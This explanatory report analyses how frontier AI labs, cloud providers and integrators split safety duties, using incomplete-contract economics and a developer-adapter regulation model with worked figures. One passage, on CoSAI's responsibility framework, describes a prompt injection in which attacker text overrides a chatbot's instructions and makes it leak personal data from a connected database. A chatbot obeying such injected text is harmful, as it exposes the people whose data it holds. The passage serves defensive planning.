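# How Frontier AI Labs and Their Cloud and Product Partners Divide Responsibility for Safety

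## The partners, their agreements and the safety duties to be divided

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many businesses that use these models never deal with the lab directly. Some buy access from a cloud partner, a large computing company (or hyperscaler) such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that supplies the lab with computing power, sells access to its models, or both. Others buy from an integrator, a company that builds a lab's model into its own product or a client's systems. When a model malfunctions or gives a user dangerous help, two or three companies may each have been able to prevent it. Their contracts, most of which are secret, may or may not specify which company was responsible for doing so.

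The categories overlap. Google trains its own frontier models, rents computing power to Anthropic and owns part of the company. Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models while selling the labs' models.

### Why labs need partners

Labs need computing power before anything else. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet to supply information about three partnerships. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), one of the cloud companies said that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained" by the computing available for training. Spending has grown a great deal since then. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on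 computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026 and has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. It must pay much of that even if demand falls, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Some safety measures annoy cloud partners and large customers, whom a lab in that position has an obvious reason to keep content.

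The same companies also supply capital. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in an April 2026 filing, Fortune (2026) reported, and Amazon may invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. FTC staff called this pattern circular spending. The investment does not carry the usual voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Any influence a cloud partner has over Anthropic's safety decisions must therefore come mostly from contract terms and Anthropic's need for the partner's computers.

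Cloud companies also help labs reach enterprise customers. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.28 billion came from enterprises that pay by usage. Large enterprises already have accounts, spending commitments and security approvals with a cloud company, so a lab that sells through that company can skip much of the procurement process.

### Weights, inference and the layers around them

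A trained model consists largely of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the code to run them and suitable chips can use or retrain the model without asking its developer. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Most customers have access only to inference, through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to a server, which returns the model's answer but not the weights.

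Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes a model's behaviour by changing or adding to its weights. It can add skills, but it can also weaken safety training. A customer can fine-tune a model without having a copy of the weights. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, customers upload data to tune certain models and have exclusive use of the tuned model, but cannot download it, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*.

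A system prompt, which Microsoft also calls a metaprompt, is a standing instruction that a developer places ahead of each user's message, for example "answer only questions about this airline's flights". It steers the model without changing its weights. A safety classifier is a separate program that reads prompts or outputs and flags or blocks those that look harmful. Microsoft runs one that screens both in real time when a customer has turned on content filtering. Labs, cloud companies and integrators can all run classifiers, so a single request may pass through several or none.

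### Four arrangements

Under a *licensed model*, the partner obtains rights to the lab's technology, runs the model itself and sells it as its own service or inside its own products. Azure OpenAI is the standard example. The FTC reported in January 2025 that Microsoft marketed the service as offering the same models OpenAI runs, with Microsoft's own security and content filtering, and that it also built large language models into its Copilot products. Microsoft and OpenAI have since renegotiated their agreement.

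Under a *cloud-operated service*, the cloud partner hosts the lab's model in a catalogue with other companies' models and runs the servers that answer requests. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Anthropic's Claude models this way through its Bedrock service. The technical setup is much the same as under a licence, since the partner's computers hold the weights in both cases, but a licensee may build on the technology, while a host mainly sells access to it. The FTC found that several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core model technology, with rights to test or commercialise it in certain cases, so the two arrangements can be hard to tell apart in practice.

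In a *lab-operated service*, by contrast, the lab runs inference on hardware that the cloud company owns, and the cloud company handles the customer relationship. AWS launched one such service, Claude Platform on AWS, in May 2026 (AWS, 2026). According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the service while AWS provides login, access control and billing. For customer workspaces created before 18 September 2026, Anthropic may still use computers outside AWS. A company can therefore buy the same Claude model through the same AWS account in two ways, with a different firm operating it in each. Anthropic also runs the inference for Claude on Microsoft's Foundry.

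The last arrangement is the *integrated product*, in which an integrator calls the model from its own software. One example is Momentic, a software-testing company that appears as a customer in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Its clients describe a test in plain English, and Momentic uses Claude, running on Microsoft's cloud, to work through the client's interface and check that everything functions. This arrangement always depends on another one, because somebody has to serve the model. It also adds a layer of rules, because the integrator is a customer of the model provider and has customers of its own. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, advises integrators that they must follow the provider's terms and make sure their own customers' use does not break them.

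### Seven duties

A safety duty is a task that reduces the chance or the harm of a model's misuse or malfunction, and that a contract, a law or plain practice assigns to somebody. Seven of them matter most between partners:

- Release approval: deciding that a model is safe enough to offer, and to whom.
- Custody of weights: guarding the model against theft and unauthorised use.
- Modification: changing the model and checking that the changed version still behaves. When someone other than the original developer does this, it is downstream modification.
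- Withdrawal: making a model unavailable after its release.
- Misuse monitoring: automated or human checking of prompts and outputs for signs of harmful use.
- Incident reporting: informing partners, customers or authorities when something has gone wrong.
- Compensation: paying for harm, directly or through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses.

Who can carry out each duty depends mainly on who runs the machines, and the entries below are inferred from that. A contract may still forbid something that is technically possible or require something that is technically difficult.

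| Duty | Licensed model | Cloud-operated service | Lab-operated service | Integrated product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | Lab, by supplying the weights; partner, by opening the service | Lab, by supplying the weights; cloud, by opening the service | Lab; cloud can decline to offer it | Integrator, for its own product |
| Custody of weights | Lab and partner | Lab and cloud | Lab, on the cloud's machines | Whichever company serves the model |
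| Modification | Lab and partner | Lab and cloud; customers where the cloud offers fine-tuning | Lab | Integrator, by system prompt and filters, or by fine-tuning where on offer |
| Withdrawal | Partner | Cloud | Lab; cloud can cut off access or hardware | Integrator, for its own product; the serving company, for everyone |
| Misuse monitoring | Partner | Cloud; lab only if the cloud shares data | Lab; cloud sees billing and identity data | Integrator, for its own users; the serving company, for the requests it receives |
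| Incident reporting | Partner, for the service; lab, for flaws it finds in the model | Cloud, for the service; lab, for flaws it finds in the model | Lab; cloud, for hardware and access failures | Integrator, for harm to its users; the serving company, for the rest |
| Compensation | Lab or partner | Lab or cloud | Lab or cloud | Integrator, cloud or lab |

The arrangements differ most on withdrawal. A lab that discovers a dangerous flaw can switch off a service it operates, but if a partner operates the service, the lab has to ask the partner and rely on its contract. Monitoring varies nearly as much. For models that Microsoft hosts and bills by usage in the older version of Foundry, Microsoft does not share prompts or outputs with the company that made the model. AWS requires customers to accept such sharing for certain Bedrock models, but it also offers zero data retention, under which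 nobody stores prompts and outputs after the service has answered, so investigators cannot review them later. Compensation hardly depends on technology, since anyone with money can pay.

Commercial terms can also affect a duty that looks purely technical. The FTC found that in at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. A lab bound by such a term cannot try a model out on its own customers and see the results before offering it there.

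### What each company can see

To perform a safety duty, a company must know that it is needed as well as be able to do it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how this knowledge is divided along the supply chain. The developer knows a model's limitations and known failure modes but not how people will use it. The company that adapts the model for a particular purpose is often smaller and less technically capable, yet it makes its changes in the settings where harm occurs. The final business user understands its own use best but may never have heard of the failure modes. Commercial confidentiality prevents companies from sharing some of what they know. Other risks arise only when two companies' components interact, so neither company could have found them alone.

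Reed and colleagues therefore argue that placing all the responsibility on one party makes it answerable for things it does not know about or control. Microsoft funded the research and has a stake in how responsibility is divided, but the proposal would subject developers and integrators to more regulation, and the description of what each party knows is hard to dispute. The paper is a legal analysis and does not measure how much information partners exchange in private.

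### The shared responsibility model and its limits

Cloud companies have long divided security duties between themselves and their customers. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* describes the usual division, in which AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, such as the sensitivity of its data and its legal obligations. The division depends on the type of service. In Microsoft's version, a customer that runs software in its own data centre is responsible for everything, and it hands more of the work to the provider as it moves from rented machines to finished applications.

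This division works well for ordinary breaches. If a customer leaves a storage folder open to the internet, both sides can see that the fault lies in the permissions, which were the customer's job, and not in the provider's disks. It assumes that the product works as its maker specified and that problems come from intruders or bad settings. But a language model can give a teenager harmful medical advice even when nobody has broken into or misconfigured the system. Its behaviour depends on the lab's training, any later fine-tuning, the system prompt, the filters and the user's own words, so the same weights may respond safely under one system prompt and badly under another. The old division also has only two parties. AWS's account of Bedrock covers AWS and the customer but not the lab that trained the model. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the customer is responsible for the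 content it generates, even though it cannot inspect the model.

Microsoft and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, have both tried to update the scheme. Microsoft says that on its AI platform services it "shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning, and integration", which names the tasks but doesn't divide them. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) is much more specific. It has five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model provider) and a rule that every component should have exactly one accountable party. In its worked example, an attacker feeds a chatbot text that overrides its instructions, known as a prompt injection, and the chatbot leaks personal data from a connected database. The lab is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, the cloud company for keeping its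 customers' systems apart, the application developer for guardrails and data access, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and planning its response. Without such a split, CoSAI expects the lab to blame the configuration, the cloud company to blame its customer and the application team to blame the model.

Responsibility is relatively easy to assign in this example, because a leak is a security breach that some barrier should have prevented. It is harder to assign for fine-tuning. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and has the application developer carry it out, with the cloud company in support. On a cloud-operated service, the lab may see neither the training data nor the tuned model's outputs. It would then be accountable for something it can neither observe nor stop, which is the mismatch that Reed and colleagues describe. CoSAI's scheme is also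 voluntary, and when it was published in May 2026, AWS had no shared responsibility model of its own for AI.

### Public and private documents

Four kinds of company document are publicly available. Announcements give launch dates and the outline of a deal, but they are written to promote it. Service terms set out what a customer agrees to. Technical documentation is often the most informative about who operates what, but it describes how the service is meant to work, and companies revise it without notice. Securities filings are better evidence than press releases because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in them, but their risk sections cover risks to shareholders and only incidentally risks to the public.

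Even public documents about the same service can describe the partners' roles differently. For Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic says that it is the processor of prompts and outputs and that AWS handles billing and identity data. AWS describes both companies as "independent data processors" and applies its own service terms together with Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. The two accounts are probably compatible, but a customer trying to find out who must report a leaked prompt would have to read several documents from the two companies. AWS also excludes the service from its standard compliance certifications and makes customers solely responsible for checking that it meets their legal requirements.

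The partners' agreements mostly stay private, along with revenue shares, technical access rights, any safety schedules and companies' notices to each other after an incident. The FTC read some of these documents and published its findings with redactions, which hide, for example, what one partnership gave the cloud company input on. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used automated searches and a language model to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 public documents. The resulting map is useful for seeing who supplies whom, but even a search on this scale misses private deals.

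## What incomplete-contract theory says about who should decide

Partnership agreements, including the unpublished ones, probably leave many safety questions unanswered. A lab and a cloud company that signed in 2023 could hardly have written detailed rules for models that nobody had yet trained. Economists call a contract that does not cover every situation an incomplete contract, and since the 1980s they have developed a theory of what happens in the situations it leaves out.

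*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the usual reasons contracts have gaps. The parties may not think of an event, may find it too expensive to draft terms for it, or may know that no court could verify whether it had happened. Some leave a question open to settle once they know more. A party may also stay silent strategically, because asking for a clause about a failure would reveal that it thinks the failure likely. A lab worried about a particular weakness in its model has the same reason to keep quiet when it negotiates with a cloud partner.

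### Residual control and hold-up

In incomplete-contract theory, the owner of an asset decides any use of it that the contract does not cover. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called this the residual control right. They arrived at the idea in 1983 while trying to explain why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it, as Hart recalls in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017). *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart 1986) gives the example of a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of books and then wants more. If the contract does not provide for a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. In a cloud-operated AI service, the cloud company's servers, which hold the weights, correspond to the press. If the lab discovers a flaw that the contract does not cover, the cloud company decides whether the model stays up.

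The gap becomes expensive when one side depends on the other. Hart's standard case is a power plant built next to a coal mine. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The contract allows the mine to deliver high-ash coal, which is cheap to dig but costly to burn. The plant can ask for cleaner coal, but the mine can charge a great deal for it because hauling coal from elsewhere would cost even more. This is called hold-up, in which one party uses its partner's dependence to extract better terms after the partner has invested.

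Most of the damage comes before any hold-up happens, because a plant owner who expects it will build at an equal distance from several mines, and both sides lose the savings from being neighbours. Buying the mine removes that fear, but it gives the mine's manager less reason to look for a better way of digging, since the manager now needs permission to try one and expects the new owner to take part of the gain. A lab that rewrites its software for one cloud's chips is in the plant owner's position, and so is a cloud company that builds its monitoring tools around one lab's model.

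### How control changes effort

Grossman and Hart turned this story into a model with two dates. At date 0 the partners sign, and each then makes an investment that the contract cannot cover, because the investment is too complex to describe or no court could check it. Much safety work fits that description. A contract can require a lab to run a list of tests before a release, but it can hardly specify how thoroughly the staff look for failures not on the list. At date 1 the open question becomes clear, both partners see the same facts, and they bargain over what to do.

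Bargaining costs nothing in the model, so the partners always end up with the decision that is best for them jointly. Control affects only how they share the proceeds. Each has a default payoff, which is what it would get if the talks failed, and the two split equally whatever they gain by agreeing:

payoff = own default + ½ × (joint value − both defaults)

The partner with control has the better default because it can go ahead alone. At date 0, each partner can expect the full value of any work that would pay off even without the other's consent, but only half the value of work that needs consent. Since each partner bears the whole cost of its own work in both cases, it does too little of the work that needs consent.

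### A lab and a cloud company

As an example with invented figures, suppose a lab puts effort i into finding and fixing a model's failures. Each unit of effort is worth 10 to the partnership, and the total cost is i²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The cloud company puts effort j into detecting abuse, which is worth 6 per unit and costs j²/2 in total. Neither effort creates any value unless someone later makes the right decision about how to run the model, and the contract does not cover that decision.

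If the partners could specify effort in the contract, they would raise each partner's effort until the next unit cost as much as it was worth. At effort i, the next unit costs i, so the ideal efforts are 10 and 6. The surplus is then (100 − 50) + (36 − 18) = 68.

Under lab control, the lab can use its own work without asking anyone, so it counts the full 10 per unit of effort and chooses i = 10. The cloud company needs the lab's agreement to use its work, so it counts only 3 per unit and chooses j = 3. The surplus is 50 + 13.5 = 63.5. Under cloud control the positions reverse, with i = 5 and j = 6, and the surplus is 37.5 + 18 = 55.5. Under a mutual veto, neither can act alone, so each counts only half the value of its effort. They choose i = 5 and j = 3, and the surplus is 51. The joint Microsoft–OpenAI board is the obvious candidate for this case.

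In general, halving a partner's incentive reduces total value by one-eighth of the square of what a unit of its effort is worth. Here the loss is 12.5 if the lab's incentive is halved and 4.5 if the cloud company's is. A mutual veto causes both losses. Control should therefore go to the party whose investment matters most.

The partners may not give the lab control, even though their combined payoff is higher that way, because control is valuable to whoever has it. After bargaining and effort costs, the lab gets 59 if it has control and 12.5 if the cloud company does, while the cloud company gets 4.5 and 43. The cloud company would therefore give up control for anything above 38.5, and the lab would pay up to 46.5. But a lab that has spent all its money on computing can't make that payment. Hart describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which a founder has the same problem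 with an investor. In their solution, control shifts with circumstances, typically to the investor when the business does badly. Economists have looked at biotechnology contracts to see whether a shortage of money has the same effect there. The argument gives some reason to expect that young labs signed away more control than was good for either side.

### Where the example is too simple

In the example, one decision determines the value of both efforts, but partners can often divide decisions between them. Grossman and Hart prove that separate control comes close to the ideal when each party's payoff depends almost entirely on its own assets. If the lab alone decides how to retrain the model, the cloud alone decides how to check its customers' identities, and neither choice affects the other, both choose their ideal effort and the surplus returns to 68. It makes sense for partners to divide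 whatever decisions they can this way before arguing about the rest.

When assets are useless without each other, splitting their ownership can weaken the incentive to invest. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives the example of a chef and a skipper who serve a tycoon on a yacht. Each of the three can take an action worth 240 if they have the use of the whole yacht. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, the tycoon must reach agreement with both and keeps a third of the value of the tycoon's own action, or 80. If the chef owns the whole yacht, the tycoon bargains only with the chef and keeps half, or 120. The chef's return rises from 120 to 240, and the skipper loses nothing because the skipper needed the chef's consent anyway. Model weights and the servers that run them are also useless without each other. An integrator that needs consent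 from both a lab and a cloud company is therefore in the tycoon's position, and has less reason to invest in safety itself than if it needed consent from only one of them.

Control over assets is also worth less when only certain people can use them. Hart points out that buying the mine achieves little if only its manager can run it, because the manager can then demand a huge raise. Under the standard theory, as Hart and Holmstrom (2002) summarise it, assets should therefore belong to people with indispensable skills as well as to those who make the most important investments. A cloud partner with a copy of the weights can keep a model running or switch it off, but it may be unable to repair a serious flaw without the researchers who trained the model.

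The example also rules out excessive effort. In Grossman and Hart's general model, the party in control may invest more than is jointly ideal, because its effort would benefit it even more if talks failed and it could make every decision in its own interest. Overinvestment would be less of a worry for safety work that also protects outsiders.

Grossman and Hart applied their theory to insurance, where either the company or the agent may own the list of clients. In property and casualty insurance, such as car and home policies, good service from the agent helps persuade customers to renew, so the agent should own the list. Life insurance customers switch less whatever the agent does, so there is less reason for the agent to own it. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance and about 12% in life insurance. This fits the theory, but it is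 only a correlation in a single industry. Grossman and Hart point out that a rival explanation, based on advertising, does not account for the gap.

*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) applies the theory to integrators that sell specialised AI products for fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. These companies are under pressure to hand the customer's workflow to a general-purpose agent. The agent's provider can spread its spending on better planning across every industry, but it has little reason to build audit trails that only accountants need. The specialist does have a reason, provided it keeps control of the trails and the revenue they bring. If it gives up that control, Hydari and Muzaffar expect the trails and review procedures to deteriorate, because nobody will have enough at stake to maintain them. They offer no data, but the mechanism is the same as in the example.

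### Harm to outsiders

So far, only the partners have gained from safety work. Suppose each unit of i also prevents 5 of harm to outsiders, for instance by making the model less useful to fraudsters. A unit is then worth 15 to society, and the socially best i is 15. However the partners divide control, the lab chooses at most 10, because neither partner can collect the other 5 per unit from the outsiders who benefit.

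| Who decides | Lab's effort i | Cloud's effort j | Partners' surplus | Surplus including harm spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual veto | 5 | 3 | 51 | 76 |
| Cloud | 5 | 6 | 55.5 | 80.5 |
| Lab | 10 | 3 | 63.5 | 113.5 |
| Complete contract between the partners | 10 | 6 | 68 | 118 |
| Social ideal | 15 | 6 | 55.5 | 130.5 |

Even a perfect contract between the partners falls 12.5 short of the best outcome for society, because the other people it affects have no part in negotiating it. The choice of who decides also matters more than the partners realise. If the cloud provider decides instead of the lab, the partners lose 8, but society loses 33.

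The partners may even pick the wrong party. Suppose each unit of the cloud's abuse detection spares outsiders harm worth 5, while the lab's work spares them none. The partners still prefer lab control, which gives them 63.5, compared with 55.5 under cloud control. Including the harm spared, cloud control is better, with a total of 85.5 compared with 78.5. So two companies' free agreement on who controls a safety decision is weak evidence that they chose well for anyone else.

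### Quality that a court cannot verify

Control affects the kind of effort a company makes as well as the amount. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny ask when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a contractor. Their answer depends on noncontractible quality, which is quality that matters but that a court could not verify well enough to enforce.

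The manager of the service can look for ways to save money and to improve quality. Effort e on saving cuts costs by c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). A private contractor can cut costs without permission and keeps all of c(e), while the government bears b(e). If each unit of effort costs 1, the efficient amount is where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, but the contractor continues until c′(e) = 1, which cuts costs too far. To be paid for an improvement in quality, the contractor has to negotiate a higher price, and it keeps only half the gain. A public employee needs approval for either kind of change and is replaceable, so the employee has only a weak incentive to pursue either. The contractor is usually cheaper, and its quality may be higher or lower.

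According to Hart and his co-authors, American prison contracts were detailed about food, hygiene and medical care but left large gaps on the quality of guards and their use of force. A contractor could save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaching the contract. The evidence they cite indicates that private prisons are more violent, and they conclude that the case for contracting out is weak for maximum-security prisons and stronger where violence is a small problem and new ideas are valuable.

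This could happen with AI. A cloud company that has promised to "monitor for abuse" could meet the promise with a cheap classifier and very few human reviewers. It would keep the savings, while most of the loss would fall on the lab's reputation and the victims. A lab could do the same to its partner by shortening the tests before a release. Competition helps where customers notice quality, as parents may with schools, but few customers can see how carefully a provider screens other people's prompts. Hart doubts that nonprofit status is a full remedy either, since managers can spend the savings on higher salaries.

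### Who knows enough to decide

The models above assume that both partners have the same information when they bargain, but companies in the AI supply chain do not, as Reed and colleagues describe. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) addresses this problem by distinguishing formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

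"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a principal who has the formal right to choose among projects, some of them disastrous, and an agent who can also study them. If the principal learns the facts, it picks the project it prefers. If it doesn't, it approves the agent's proposal, as long as their interests overlap enough to make the proposal better than doing nothing. Suppose a cloud company can veto a release but learns enough to judge it only 20% of the time, while the lab does so 90% of the time. The cloud company's preference then prevails in 20% of cases and the lab's in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The lab therefore has most of the real authority, even though the cloud company has all the formal authority.

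When a principal checks more, the agent expects to be overruled and puts less work into finding good proposals, so the principal may do better by staying too busy to interfere. I would not apply that advice to safety unchanged, because the model leaves out the errors that a second, independent test can catch. The model's account of rubber-stamping seems more useful. A partner that relies on the lab's own evaluations and loses revenue whenever a launch is late will usually approve. It needs its own testers and access for its veto to have any force.

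### Promises that no court enforces

Partners also rely on understandings that they keep because both value future dealings. Economists call these relational contracts. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy set out when they hold in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). The partners keep a promise if

G ≤ ΔS / r

where G is what they could gain between them by cheating once, ΔS is the extra surplus that the promise brings every year, and r is the rate at which they discount the future.

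In the worked example, suppose the lab has control but promises the cloud company full credit for its abuse detection. If the cloud company believes the promise, j rises to 6 and the yearly surplus rises from 63.5 to 68, so ΔS is 4.5. At a discount rate of 10%, the promise is worth 45, and a one-off temptation of 20 will not break it. Partners who expect to separate soon discount later years more heavily. At a rate of 50%, the promise is worth only 9, and the same temptation will break it. An informal safety commitment can therefore fail because the partners expect to separate soon, even if their opinion of the commitment has not changed.

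Grossman and Hart doubted that reputation had much to do with ownership, since trust raises the surplus whoever owns the assets. But Baker and his co-authors showed that ownership changes the temptation to cheat. A buyer who owns the asset can take the finished work and refuse to pay the promised bonus, while a supplier who owns it can threaten to sell elsewhere. So it may be better to give control to the party less tempted to abuse it, even if the other party's investment matters more.

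The partners' incentive to keep a promise also depends on what happens after a breach. Baker and his co-authors assume that the partners then reassign control in whatever way works best without trust. If they cannot, and are left with a mutual veto worth 51, they lose 17 a year after a breach instead of 4.5, so they have more reason to keep their promises. But this enforcement covers only what the partners value. If a lab drops work that benefits only outsiders, its cloud partner loses nothing and has no reason to retaliate.

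### Could a cleverer contract fill the gaps?

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a serious objection to incomplete-contract theory in 1999. If both partners know how much effort each has made, a well-designed contract can get them to reveal it, so neither needs control as an incentive.

Hart explains the method with the coal mine. The manager reports that the coal costs 100 to dig. The plant can accept this and pay by an agreed formula, or it can challenge her and claim that the true cost is 80. If the plant challenges her, she pays a large fine to a third party and can then sell at 90. If her true cost is 80, she gains by selling, which exposes the lie, and the plant collects the fine. If her true cost is 100, she refuses to sell, and the plant also pays a fine. Both can work this out in advance, so the manager tells the truth and the plant has no reason to challenge her. The contract can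 then reward her for efficiency whoever owns the mine.

According to VoxEU, Hart turned away from the theory for which he is best known because of this argument. The theory still holds under certain assumptions, such as that the partners can use no third party and can always renegotiate afterwards, but Hart finds these uncomfortably strong. He also knows of no real contract that uses Maskin and Tirole's method, eighteen years after they published it. The method can fail if the parties are even slightly unsure of what the other knows, which nearly rules it out for a lab and a cloud company that see different parts of the same system.

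Hart concluded that people are not fully rational, and in 2008 he and John Moore proposed a different theory. In their theory, a contract signed when both sides could still go elsewhere becomes their reference point for what is fair. A party that later gets less than the contract would have allowed feels cheated and responds by *shading*, which means keeping to the letter of the contract but performing less well. No clever mechanism removes this problem, because a party can resent the outcome whenever the mechanism allows more than one.

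In a simple example, a buyer values a product at 20, and the seller's cost will be 10 or, with probability π, 16. A flexible contract lets the buyer later choose any price from 10 to 16, so the two can always trade. But when the cost is 10, the buyer pays 10, and the seller feels aggrieved by 6 because he hoped for 16. If the seller's shading costs the buyer half of that grievance, the buyer gains 7 instead of 10. A contract that fixes the price at 10 causes no grievance, but the two don't trade when the cost is 16. With these figures, the fixed-price contract is better whenever π is below 3/7.

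Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested the idea on students who played buyers and sellers. Buyers often chose rigid contracts and earned more from them. Purely selfish sellers would never have shaded, because it cost them a little, so flexible contracts should have done better. But sellers shaded a good deal under flexible contracts, even though buyers offered more than the minimum, and rarely shaded under fixed prices. Flexible contracts did better when buyers could explain their pricing plans in advance, but the trade-off remained.

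This only partly answers Maskin and Tirole. It explains why contracts stay simple, but it depends on a particular psychology, and companies with legal departments may not hold grudges as students do. Hart admits that economists still have no widely agreed theory of incomplete contracts. But shading is a plausible danger in safety work. A partner that feels badly treated over revenue can answer incident questions slowly or send the minimum data without breaching the contract.

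### Making control depend on safety

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), the newest model, adds outsiders to the formal theory. It covers AI agents that operate inside a user's account on someone else's platform, such as a shopping agent logged in as the customer. The user, the agent's provider and the platform each make investments that no contract covers, then bargain over the gains. The agent also creates risks of fraud, privacy leaks and overload, which decrease as its provider invests more.

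Zhang and Xu compare three assignments of control. If the platform may block any agent, users and providers fear hold-up and invest less. If users have a right to bring in an agent, investment rises, but the provider does too little to prevent harm because it bears only part of the harm it could prevent. The third assignment, *certified delegation*, requires the platform to admit any agent whose measured risk is below a set limit and lets it refuse any other.

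| Who controls the agent's access | Welfare in the simulation | Loss against the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| User, if the agent is certified | 9.86 | 9.5% |
| Ideal | 10.90 | none |

Only the ranking deserves any weight, because Zhang and Xu chose the parameters for illustration and their figures for output, risk and investment do not add up to their welfare totals. They report 10.90 for the ideal case, but their formula gives about 6.5. Certification came out ahead in 13 of their 14 variants of the model, but only for a fairly narrow range of limits. The best limit required more investment than providers would choose, so it might need subsidies or bonds. Nearly all the benefit came from extra productive investment. Their assumptions made harm to outsiders tiny, about 0.04 against an output of 9.5, so the simulation is of little use for judging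 technologies whose main danger is to outsiders.

Conditional control does carry over to labs and their partners. A cloud company might keep the right to refuse a new model until the lab had passed an agreed set of tests, and then lose that right. This would stop the cloud company from using its veto to extract better terms after the lab had passed, and would still give the lab a reason to do the safety work. It would work only for qualities that somebody can measure, so it would not solve the problem of noncontractible quality. The partners would also have to agree on who runs the tests. Zhang and Xu observe that a platform knows its own systems best but can use safety requirements to keep out rivals, while a government agency may be too slow. Where the platform competes with the companies it would be judging, as the big cloud companies do with the labs, Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors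 under public supervision.

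## Who invests in safety when a developer and an adapter share the revenue

In Grossman and Hart's model, both partners invest at the same time, but safety work on an AI model usually happens in sequence. A lab trains and tests the model, then an integrator fine-tunes it, adds filters and checks it for a particular use. Each company can save money by leaving safety work to the other, and a rule that binds only one of them may change what both do.

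Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this sequence with two players. The developer makes a general-purpose model, as a lab does, and the adapter turns it into a product for one market, as an integrator does. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the adapter or both.
2. The developer brings the model to safety level x.
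3. The adapter raises it to a final level s, which cannot be below x.
4. The product earns revenue r for each unit of final safety. The developer takes a share δ and the adapter takes the rest.

Either company can walk away, in which case neither earns anything. Otherwise their profits are:

developer's profit = δrs − c₀x²

adapter's profit = (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − x)²

The coefficients c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. Laufer and colleagues assume customers will pay for safety, so revenue in their model rises with it.

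### How a weak floor lowers safety

Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of safety, the companies have agreed to split it equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each company then receives 2 for every unit of final safety. Without any rules, the developer stops at x = 1 because adding more would cost it more than the 2 per unit it would receive. The adapter adds 1 for the same reason. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

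Now a regulator requires the adapter's product to reach a safety level of 1.6, which is below its current level of 2. The developer can now contribute nothing and rely on the adapter to reach 1.6 alone. The adapter would earn 2 × 1.6 − 1.6² = 0.64, which is still better than walking away. The developer would earn 3.2 at no cost, which is more than the 3 it earned before, so it contributes nothing and final safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

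Before the rule, supplying no safety would not have been profitable for the developer. The adapter would have added 1 whatever it received, leaving the product at level 1 and revenue at 2. The floor makes the adapter supply the missing safety. Laufer and colleagues call it *backfiring* when a floor leads to lower final safety than no floor.

| Floor | Developer supplies | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
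|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer 1, adapter 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Developer 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Adapter 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| Developer 2, adapter 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adding a floor of 1 for the developer restores final safety to 2, because the developer can no longer withdraw its work. With equal shares, only floors on the adapter between 1.5 and 2 reduce safety. Below 1.5, the developer does better by investing as before, and a floor of 2 or more cannot leave safety below its original level. A strict floor on the adapter alone raises safety, but at 2.5 the developer takes all the profit, doing just enough safety work to keep the adapter from leaving the deal.

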